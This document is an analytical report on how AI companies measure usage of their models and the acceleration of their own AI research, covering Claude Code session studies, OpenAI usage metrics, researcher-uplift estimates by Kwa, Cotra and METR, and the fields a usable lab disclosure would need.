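Claude read each transcript and assigned the session to one of nine kinds of work. Writing new code made up 25% of sessions, fixing code 26%, and testing code or directing other agents 5%. Another 17% involved operating software (such as deploying or monitoring it), 14% planning changes or understanding existing systems, and 13% analysing data or writing documents. Automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or changing code.

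The mix shifted over the seven months:

| Share of sessions | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% |
| Analysing data and writing documents | About 10% | About 20% |

On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions by the agent. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, but this counts all the time the agent was running, even if the user was doing something else.

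Claude could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, using clues such as file names and legal documents. Software and mathematical occupations were the largest group, followed by business and finance. Management, sales and legal occupations grew fastest outside software. The labels here describe the user, so a lawyer who built a contract-checking script counted as a lawyer.

Success rates depend heavily on the definition of success. Anthropic counts a session as a "verified success" if Claude judges that the user achieved the goal and the transcript contains firm evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's confirmation. Among sessions that changed code, 34% of software workers' sessions and 29% of everyone else's met this standard. If partial success is enough, the rates are 89% and 88%.

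Success varied more with users' expertise in the task than with their occupation. In comparisons between sessions of the same kind and estimated value, apparent novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and it judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly for other reasons could therefore make its user look less expert. The transcripts also don't show whether anyone used the code afterwards.

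The March issue reported that people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier succeeded more often than newer users, by about 4 percentage points after adjusting for task, model and country. They may have learned to use it better, but the gap could also arise because people who joined at the same time, had poor results and left are missing from the data.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft count

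OpenAI counts messages, whereas Anthropic counts conversations. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, uses a sample of messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026 on plans that individuals usually manage. The sample excludes business accounts and Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

OpenAI sorts messages into "asking" for information, "doing" (having ChatGPT produce something or perform a task) and "expressing" feelings or views, rather than into automation and augmentation. In its 2025 study of ChatGPT, OpenAI classed about half of messages as asking. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. Doing is not the same as automation, since a request for a draft counts as doing even if the user then spends an hour improving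 it with ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* measures business use by counting output tokens. In June 2026, Codex generated 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers received from Codex and ChatGPT combined. Agents produce more text per job, so a share of tokens differs from a share of tasks. If an average Codex request generated ten times as many tokens as an average ChatGPT request, Codex would have handled about 15% of requests.

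In the same publication, OpenAI ranks companies by output tokens per active user and reports that the top tenth generated 8.3 times as many as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI reported a gap of 3.5 times in the first issue of the series, but measured it per worker, so that figure isn't comparable with the other two.

Growth rates by profession can also mislead when professions start with different numbers of users. Between February and the summer, the number of weekly Codex users at enterprise customers grew 108-fold in legal work and fivefold in engineering. If legal work had started with 10 users and engineering with 1,000, legal work would have added 1,070 users and engineering 4,000.

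*How Organizations Use AI* (2026), an OpenAI working paper, measures weekly messages per active user of ChatGPT Enterprise. Six months after their companies adopted it, early-career employees were sending 13 more messages a week than executives, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026). OpenAI contrasts this with surveys that find more use among leaders. Both findings can be right, because leaders may be more likely to use AI but send fewer messages when they do.

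The working paper also reports the share of active users who did each kind of task in a week. TechInformed reports that more than half used ChatGPT for documentation or technical writing, but cautions against comparing these percentages with surveys of firms. This measure is closer to an adoption rate than a share of messages is, because it counts people, but it leaves out employees who didn't use ChatGPT that week.

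Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex users and found that their number had grown more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of individual users in the study had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours, as estimated by an AI model. This doesn't mean that a quarter of requests are that long. If only one request in a hundred were, a user who sent 30 requests would have a 26% chance of having sent at least one:

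$$1 - 0.99^{30} = 0.26$$

Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025) separates what the user wants from what the AI does, and matches both to O*NET work activities. If a mechanic asks how to find an engine fault, the user's goal is diagnosing equipment and the AI's action is giving technical advice. A method that assigns one label per conversation can record only one of these. In some of its research, OpenAI also used O*NET, matching each message to a "detailed work activity", a broader unit than the occupation-specific tasks in Anthropic's Index.

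| Source | Unit | What the figures measure | What they exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, chat | Conversation | Share by task, purpose or output | Claude Code |
| Economic Index, API | API record | Share by task | API traffic through other companies |
| Claude Code study | Interactive session | Share by kind of work, and success | Automated runs and third-party editors |
| OpenAI Signals | Message | Share by topic or by asking, doing and expressing | Business accounts and Codex |
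| *Enterprise signals* | Output token | Tokens per active user, and Codex's share | Individual plans |
| *How Organizations Use AI* | Active user | Messages per week, and share doing each task | Staff who don't use ChatGPT |

Google's DORA figures don't fit in this table because they come from a survey and not from the logs of Google's products.

### Why a share of conversations is not an adoption rate

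Suppose coding falls from 40% to 35% of a chatbot's traffic while total traffic doubles. For every 100 conversations before, of which 40 were about coding, there are now 200, of which 70 are about coding. Coding use has therefore risen 1.75-fold:

$$\frac{\text{coding now}}{\text{coding before}} = \frac{0.35}{0.40} \times 2 = 1.75$$

When an activity's share of traffic falls, the activity has still grown if total traffic grew by a factor larger than the old share divided by the new one. Debugging fell from 33% to 19% of Claude Code sessions, so the number of debugging sessions rose if total sessions grew by a factor of more than 1.74. It almost certainly did rise, because JetBrains' surveys found that roughly 3% of developers used Claude Code in 2025 and 18% did in January 2026.

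Gizmodo reported that the work-related share of ChatGPT use fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, and linked the drop to companies' failure to profit from AI. But the amount of work use still grew if total use rose to more than 1.74 times its June 2024 level.

Coding appears to have moved from Claude.ai to the API. Its share of chat fell by 18%, but the number of coding conversations would still have risen if total chat traffic grew by more than 22%. Anthropic reports that a wave of new sign-ups around February brought in more casual users, who would have lowered coding's share even if every programmer had stayed. Some programmers surely did switch to Claude Code, but the shares alone can't show how many.

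Even with totals, a share of conversations would not show how many people use AI for a task. If 10 programmers each have 35 conversations a week about code, and 65 other people each have 10 about something else, coding makes up 35% of the 1,000 conversations, but the programmers are only 13% of the users. An adoption rate would also need to count people who use no AI or only another company's, and they don't appear in the logs.

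Coding's share of usage varies widely by company. Computer programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's 2025 study, while computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations. The dates, units and categories differ, but much of this eightfold gap probably reflects the customers each company attracts. When a programmer switches from ChatGPT to Claude, coding's share falls at OpenAI and rises at Anthropic, but the number of programmers using AI stays the same.

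Excluding traffic can also skew results within a single company. Anthropic's Claude Code study omits non-interactive use, which the company says is a substantial share of activity. Much of this use comes from automated tools and pipelines, so omitting it makes Claude Code use look more closely supervised than it is.

### What the series can support

As in counts of AI-written code, classifier errors distort rare categories most. Suppose Claude recognises 90% of the conversations in a category and wrongly includes 1% of those outside it. The correction from the previous section would change a published coding share of 35% to 38%. It would change a published legal share of 2% to 1.1%, because nearly half of the conversations labelled as legal would be mistakes.

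Changes over time are more robust, provided the error rates stay the same. With these rates, a true rise of 10 percentage points would appear as a rise of 8.9 points. Figures are no longer comparable with earlier ones after a new classifier, a reworded question or an added product such as Cowork, so forecasters should treat the June 2026 output labels as the start of a new series.

The shares can also show how one kind of work has grown relative to another, even without totals. In October 2025, there were 2.4 Claude Code sessions spent fixing code for each one spent operating software. By April 2026, there were 0.9. Whatever happened to total use, the growth factor for operating software was about 2.6 times that for fixing code. This is good evidence that agents were moving into the work around programming, at least among Claude Code's interactive users.

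Comparisons of automation work best within one type of task, as with the blog posts, because a change in the overall average may only mean that people used the AI for different tasks. Even then, these comparisons show how people divide work with the AI, not whether an employer needs fewer staff.

Shares are much more useful when a company also publishes a total. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, about 20% of them "knowledge workers" other than developers. A forecaster can compare that figure, roughly a million people, with a later count or with the size of the workforce.

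## What system cards and risk reports show about use inside the labs

AI companies can use their own models before anyone else. Anthropic's staff, for example, worked with Mythos Preview before its release. What AI companies do with a model may therefore show what other software companies will do months later. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) present their employer as a possible leading indicator for the whole economy.

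Use inside a lab can also improve the technology, because a model that saves the lab's programmers time may help them build a better one, which then saves them more time.

Anthropic publishes figures on its own use in system cards, in research posts such as *When AI builds itself*, and in risk reports, which present its case about how dangerous its models are. The parts of the risk reports on automated research bear on a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic will treat progress as "dramatically accelerated" once its models are improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic therefore has conflicting incentives, because high internal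 use advertises Claude but a doubled pace of progress would put the company past its own threshold.

### Code, agent hours and output per person

In May 2026, Anthropic's software attributed more than 80% of the lines of code merged into production to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because the software misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not attributed to Claude include files that other programs generate automatically. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic attributed a "large majority" of merged code to Claude, according to Benzinga (2026). Forecasters cannot tell from that phrase whether the share had risen since May.

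*When AI builds itself* gives two baselines for the eightfold rise in code per engineer. Its opening compares today's output with 2021 to 2025, while the main text compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. The two comparisons can't both give eight, because output was flat until the end of 2024 and then climbed. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, puts output per person at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The 2024 baseline fits these figures better. The average covers everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so salespeople who start programming with Claude would pull it down.

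By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues also found more code per person, more sales per sales representative and more contracts processed. They tracked the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. This comparison rules out lasting differences between people, such as talent, as the explanation, but not changes that coincided with a new tool, such as a better model or a busier quarter.

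The six-to-one ratio is weak evidence of how much useful work the agents did. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so people now spend time building tools to keep track of the agents. Anthropic reports that human code review also became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew, and it now has Claude check every proposed change first. In a retrospective test, this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude.ai. That figure does not account for false alarms, which take up reviewers' time.

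Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code sessions succeed. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The 76% isn't comparable with the 34% "verified success" rate for software workers in the previous section, because verified success required firm evidence in the transcript.

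### Asking staff how much faster they work

In a 2025 study of its own staff, Anthropic combined a survey of 132 engineers with 53 interviews and 200,000 transcripts of their work with Claude. Researchers can compare the transcripts with what staff reported about themselves. The later staff surveys in system cards contain only self-reports.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists two of these surveys from 2026. Staff who used Claude Opus 4.6 reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean of 2.5, and for Mythos Preview the geometric mean was 4. According to the LessWrong post *wunan's shortform*, an earlier system card gave a median of 2 and a mean above 3 for "power users". The post's writer suspected that the answers were inflated.

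The choice of average matters because a few people report very large gains. Suppose five employees answer 1.5, 2, 2, 2 and 10. The median is 2, the mean is 3.5 and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together) is 2.6. Comparing one model's median with the next model's geometric mean could therefore show a rise even if nobody's answer had changed. The rise from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is probably real, since the poll of 130 research staff in March 2026 had a median of 4 as well.

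The meaning of a fourfold gain is less clear. Under the strict definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood, an AI safety research group, considers a gain of that size very unlikely. Employees who answer quickly may be thinking only of the tasks where Claude helped most. Anthropic suspects that many respondents did not think carefully about the definition.

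A survey that METR (2026) ran outside Anthropic gives lower figures. METR asked respondents how much AI changed the value of their work, rather than the amount. They estimated that AI multiplied the value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group. METR thinks they may have been thinking of its earlier experiment, in which developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. If knowing about one experiment can lower people's answers, those answers partly reflect their general beliefs about AI. METR also looked at some respondents' public work and found signs that the highest estimates were too high.

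In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It objected to the number of respondents, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate these effects. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

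A single answer can matter in a small survey. If none of 20 randomly chosen researchers believes a model can do a certain job, up to 14% of all researchers could still believe it, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 200 researchers, the limit falls to 1.5%.

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument treated full automation of research as the danger, when AI could greatly speed up research well before it replaced the researchers. A survey limited to whether a model can take over someone's job would miss this speedup. METR recommended larger samples, finer answer options, different framing and indicators that give earlier warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence outsiders couldn't see, including the survey, Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

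### The automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that each lab report the share of AI research and development done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the lab allocates its computing power. In September 2026 Anthropic tried the first measure, which grades research work by how much autonomy Claude has and doesn't depend on how productive people feel. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work.

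This figure is compatible with Claude writing more than 80% of the code. A researcher who chooses the question and plans the experiment still leads the work, even if Claude writes every line. Agents worked more autonomously in an Anthropic project from April 2026. People only chose the problem, an open one in AI safety, and wrote the scoring rules. The problem was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared results with each other. The score measured how much of the gap between a weakly supervised model and a fully trained one they could close. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power, although their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

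The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26% were a share of working time and required no human time, and the other 74% took as long as before, researchers could do about 1.35 times as much work (1/0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if Claude mostly leads projects that nobody would otherwise have started. If an index counts tasks, the share also rises whenever agents split their work into smaller tasks.

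Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessors, so they can monitor these figures. Until then, the 26% is the company's assessment of its own work. Anthropic also expects the numbers to shift if AI companies agree to slow down, so a fall in the index would not necessarily mean Claude had become less useful.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this trend, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds its own successor.) The extrapolation assumes that the research people still lead is no harder to hand over to Claude than the research it has already taken on.

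Anthropic has some evidence on that assumption. Its researchers found 129 moments in real sessions when a colleague had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's choice 64% of the time. The best model in November 2025 had scored 51%. But at 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgement is improving, but most of the measured advantage comes from moments Anthropic picked because a person had erred.

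### From eight times the code to research uplift

Kwa used the eightfold rise in code to estimate researcher uplift, meaning how much more each researcher gets done. The calculation treats research as a product of two inputs, code and everything else (reading, planning, discussing and interpreting results), and combines them with the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard tool in economics:

$$\text{research} = \text{code}^{\,\beta} \times \text{other work}^{\,1-\beta}$$

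Here $\beta$ is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code grows by a factor $M$ and other work stays the same, research grows by $M^\beta$. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding, so

$$\text{uplift} = 8^{0.5} = 2.83$$

The ceiling described in the first section, under which output can at most double when coding takes half of a researcher's time, doesn't apply here. It assumes that every piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. The Cobb-Douglas formula lets researchers replace some of one with more of the other, for instance by running ten quick experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run.

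Under the fixed-proportions assumption, the amount of code could not grow faster than the amount of research, so it could at most double too. It grew eightfold, so Kwa concludes that strictly fixed proportions are impossible. This conclusion holds only if the new code is as useful per line as the old.

Between fixed proportions and perfect interchangeability lies a range of cases, which economists describe with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. A low value means that code is of little use without more of the other work, and a high value means that one can largely stand in for the other. The Cobb-Douglas formula is the case where $\sigma$ equals 1. Kwa worked out what each value would imply, given that code output rose eightfold and that researchers divide their time sensibly:

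| Elasticity ($\sigma$) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects offset each other. When $\sigma$ = 0.5, researchers gain little from extra code, so they move time to other work and do 1.66 times as much of it. With less time spent coding, an hour of coding must now produce 23 times as much for code output to have risen eightfold. When $\sigma$ = 2, researchers spend more time coding, which explains part of the eightfold rise, so output per hour of coding has risen only 4.8-fold. Kwa dismisses the first row because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time on code.

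The balance is exact when code output has grown by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, so it is this close partly by luck, because 8 happens to be near that. If useful code had really grown 4.4-fold, the estimate would change by roughly a tenth for each unit of $\sigma$.

The share of time spent coding matters far more. Kwa chose 50% as the middle of the range colleagues found reasonable and recommends varying it in a fuller analysis. The cube root of 8 is 2, so uplift exceeds 2 only if coding took up more than a third of researchers' time. Uplift is 2.07 at 35%, the share at the hypothetical company in the first section; 3.48 at 60%, the share in the JetBrains survey that counted debugging; and 1.26 at 11%, the share Microsoft's developers reported for coding alone.

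AI probably speeds up some code more than other code. Kwa models this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming that the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, they now write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, and uplift is 2.49. Across the splits Kwa finds plausible, uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66.

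The estimate could fall further if Claude writes more lines than a person would for the same task. In METR's experiment of early 2025, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the 8-fold rise by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, and the version with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025, yet output per person more than tripled again in the next two quarters, and the newer models did not seem much wordier than the older ones. The evidence on wordiness is anecdotal, but Anthropic could settle the question with its own data.

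Even concise code can do little for research. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redoing a project's entire statistical method for one quick check. People do these things because they now take almost no effort. The formulas already account for the diminishing value of extra code, so they need a further discount only if people write more code than is worthwhile. People might do that if they find directing an agent more fun than reading papers. Kwa's method infers the value of code from the time people choose to spend on it, so it fails to the extent that they choose for other reasons.

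Kwa's central estimate after these adjustments is about 2.5. It could also be higher, because the calculation assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of the work. A gain of 1.3 there would raise the calculated result from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion. METR's own figure of 1.04 to 1.2 is also much smaller, though METR considers it too low.

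To convert researcher uplift into research speed, Kwa brings in computing power through a rule proposed by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{research speed} = \text{labour}^{\,0.55} \times \text{compute}^{\,0.45}$$

With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research go $2.83^{0.55}$, or 1.77, times as fast. Doubling the speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. This helps explain how Anthropic could report eight times as much code per person and still state, in the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. The staff poll is harder to reconcile with that statement, because a fourfold uplift would make research 2.1 times as fast under the same rule. Either 0.55 is too high a weight for labour or Anthropic discounted its employees' answers.

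The rule also shows why faster progress alone doesn't prove that AI is responsible. Kwa puts the growth of computing power at threefold a year. That would multiply the combined research input by $3^{0.45}$, or about 1.6, even if nobody used AI.

### METR's assessment of the pace of progress

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less confident in that judgement than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to show further improvement. According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators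 in the private report. "Less than two" could also describe an acceleration of 1.1, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

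METR published that review on 5 November together with a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the historical rate applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline.

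The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only one method of analysis, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

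The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz traces the published estimates over the autumn, from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card and then to METR's estimate of 1.9, which includes models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders who track only released models would find it hard to tell a lasting acceleration from a single jump, because they could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

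Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though METR does report that other factors probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it did not want to help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose these removals. It also reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question.

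METR is partly independent of Anthropic, the company it assessed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's estimate is also higher than the one Anthropic published in August, which is some evidence that METR was not simply repeating the company's view.

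Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Different baselines may explain part of the difference. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compared it with progress over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was faster than average during some stretch of that period, the ratio under the policy would be lower than METR's.

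Cotra also infers researchers' uplift from the pace of progress, and gets a much higher figure than Kwa. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. If the two contribute equally and only the methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If methods contribute two thirds of progress, the factor is 2.5. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these two have equal weight, labour uplift must be the square of the speedup in methods, or 4 to 9.

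Cotra's third step is that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months, the necessary uplift may be around 10. Staff at Anthropic informally report an uplift of about 12.

| Estimate | What has to double | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, using Greenblatt's rule | Speed of research | About 3.5 |
| Redwood Research | Overall AI progress | About 5 |
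| Cotra, when the acceleration starts | Overall AI progress | 4 to 9 |
| Cotra, after several months | Overall AI progress | About 10 |

The 12 is another self-report with the faults that METR found in the earlier ones, and Cotra calls the 10 very uncertain, so the agreement between them is weaker support than it appears. Most of the difference from Kwa comes from Cotra's first and third steps, which Kwa's estimate doesn't include. A forecaster who starts from METR's result would get very different labour uplifts from the two approaches. If AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times the old rate, as the AI Futures Project calculated, applying Greenblatt's rule directly gives a labour uplift of 2.6, close to Kwa's central estimate from lines of code. Cotra's reasoning would put the uplift several times higher.

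## What labs would have to publish for others to build baselines

AI companies already hold much of the data a forecaster needs, because they bill customers for use and log the work of their own agents. But they mostly publish percentages without totals and growth rates without starting values. They could often add the missing numbers with one more line per figure.

### The fields of a usable disclosure

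The table lists what a company would need to publish and the document that suits each field best.

| Field | What to publish | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Active users | People who used each product in a stated week, with business and individual accounts separate | Usage report |
| Active organisations | Organisations with at least five such users, by size and country | Usage report |
| Use per active user | Median days of use that week, and the heaviest tenth's share of all use | Usage report |
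| Task mix | Each task's share, the total number of conversations, and the classifier's error rates | Usage report |
| Chat and API traffic | The figures above, separately for each | Usage report |
| Agent sessions | Number of sessions, hours that agents ran, and hours that people worked with them | Usage report |
| Staff using each tool | Weekly users out of all staff, by role | Risk report |
| AI-authored share | The share, the rule for attributing a line, and the total amount of code | Risk report |
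| Delegated work | Tasks that agents completed from a description, out of all completed tasks of that kind | Risk report |
| Staff survey | Exact question, number invited, number who answered, and the spread of answers | System card or risk report |
| Date | The period that each figure covers, not the day of publication | All three |

The threshold of five users keeps one curious employee from turning a large company into an adopter.

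Labs would need to publish separate figures for chat and API traffic because people use them differently. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of API use as automation, compared with about 50% of chat. If API traffic grew from a fifth to half of all use, the combined automation rate would rise from 55% to 64% even if no customer changed how they worked.

Product names are a poor way to separate chats from agent sessions. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic began merging Cowork, its agent for office work, with the Claude.ai chat product in September 2026. A definition based on behaviour, such as whether the software ran tools on its own, would still work after the merger.

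Labs would need to publish a measure of work alongside their agent counts. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's proposed measurements, reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's busiest internal platform in August 2026. In that total, an agent waiting for a test to finish counts as much as one rebuilding a module.

### An invented disclosure, before and after repair

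Suppose a company publishes this paragraph about its coding agent:

> Use has tripled since spring, and more than half of it is coding. Nearly all our own staff use the agent. AI writes 85% of our code, agents handle a growing share of our projects, and our engineers are three times as productive.

All of it could be true, yet a forecaster could not put any of it into a baseline. The repaired version might look like this:

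| Field | Repaired figure |
|---|---|
| Active users | 2.0 million people in the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, up from 1.25 million in the week of 13 to 19 April |
| Active organisations | 40,000 with five or more users in the October week |
| Use per active user | Median of three days in the October week |
| Interactive sessions | 18 million in the October week, up from 6 million in the April week |
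| Automated runs through the API | 30 million in the October week, not included above |
| Task mix | Writing or fixing code made up 55% of interactive sessions in October and 70% in April |
| Staff using the agent | 940 of 1,000 technical staff and 300 of 500 others in the October week |
| AI-authored share | 85% of the 4 million lines merged in September, counting every line the agent first wrote and leaving out automatically generated files |
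| Delegated work | 900 of 3,000 tasks completed in September, up from 500 of 2,500 in April |
| Staff survey, September | "How many times as much work do you complete as you would without AI?" Of 1,000 technical staff invited, 120 replied: 20 answered 1, 50 answered 1.5, 30 answered 2 and 20 answered 10 |

The tripling now splits into 1.6-fold growth in users and 1.9-fold growth in sessions per user, from 4.8 to 9 a week. A forecaster would extend the two trends differently, because the number of developers limits the first but not the second. The share behind "More than half of it is coding" fell, although coding sessions more than doubled, from 4.2 million to 9.9 million.

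"Nearly all our own staff" was true of technical staff (94%) but less so of the whole company (83%). The threefold productivity gain was the mean of the survey answers, pulled up by 20 enthusiasts, and the median was 1.5. If the 880 people who didn't reply had gained nothing from AI, the mean for all 1,000 would be about 1.2.

### System cards, risk reports and usage reports

Labs publish a system card when they release a model, before most customers have used it, so the card can't describe how customers use the model. Lab staff have often worked with the model for weeks by then, so the card is a reasonable place to publish a staff survey on what the model adds compared with the previous one or with no AI.

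System cards are less suitable than risk reports for tracking internal use over time. Companies publish system cards when they release models, so a company that released nothing for six months would publish no data for those months, even if its own use of AI was changing quickly. Staff also use several models and tools at once, and risk reports cover a company's models together. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026, and each report could include the same fields on internal use.

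Labs could publish customer data in a recurring usage report such as the Anthropic Economic Index, preferably on a fixed schedule. If a company has promised the same fields every quarter, readers will notice when one is missing.

### Proposals for measuring AI research

In March 2025, METR asked the US government to measure how far the leading American AI developers had automated their research and how much they relied on AI. The most detailed proposal for doing so came a year later from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They describe 14 metrics and rate how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive it is to share. Some test what AI systems can do or how well people oversee them. Those closest to adoption are:

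| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low | Answers are subjective |
| Researchers' time by activity, from tracking software | Moderate | Low to moderate | Software can't record thinking away from the screen |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Staff may understate it |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Funding and the job market also affect hiring |
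| Computing power by purpose | Moderate to high | High | Companies may sort the same work differently |
| Computing's share of research spending | High | Moderate | Large training runs also raise it |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the written rules |

Computing's share of spending is among the easiest measures to calculate, because companies already keep the accounts and tax law supplies a standard definition of research. But it is easy to misread, because it can rise even if researchers use AI exactly as before. If a company spends $600 million on computing for research and $400 million on everything else, the share is 60%. One extra training run costing $1 billion would raise it to 80%. Reporting training separately from internal inference, the running of finished models for the company's own staff and agents,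 would remove much of this ambiguity.

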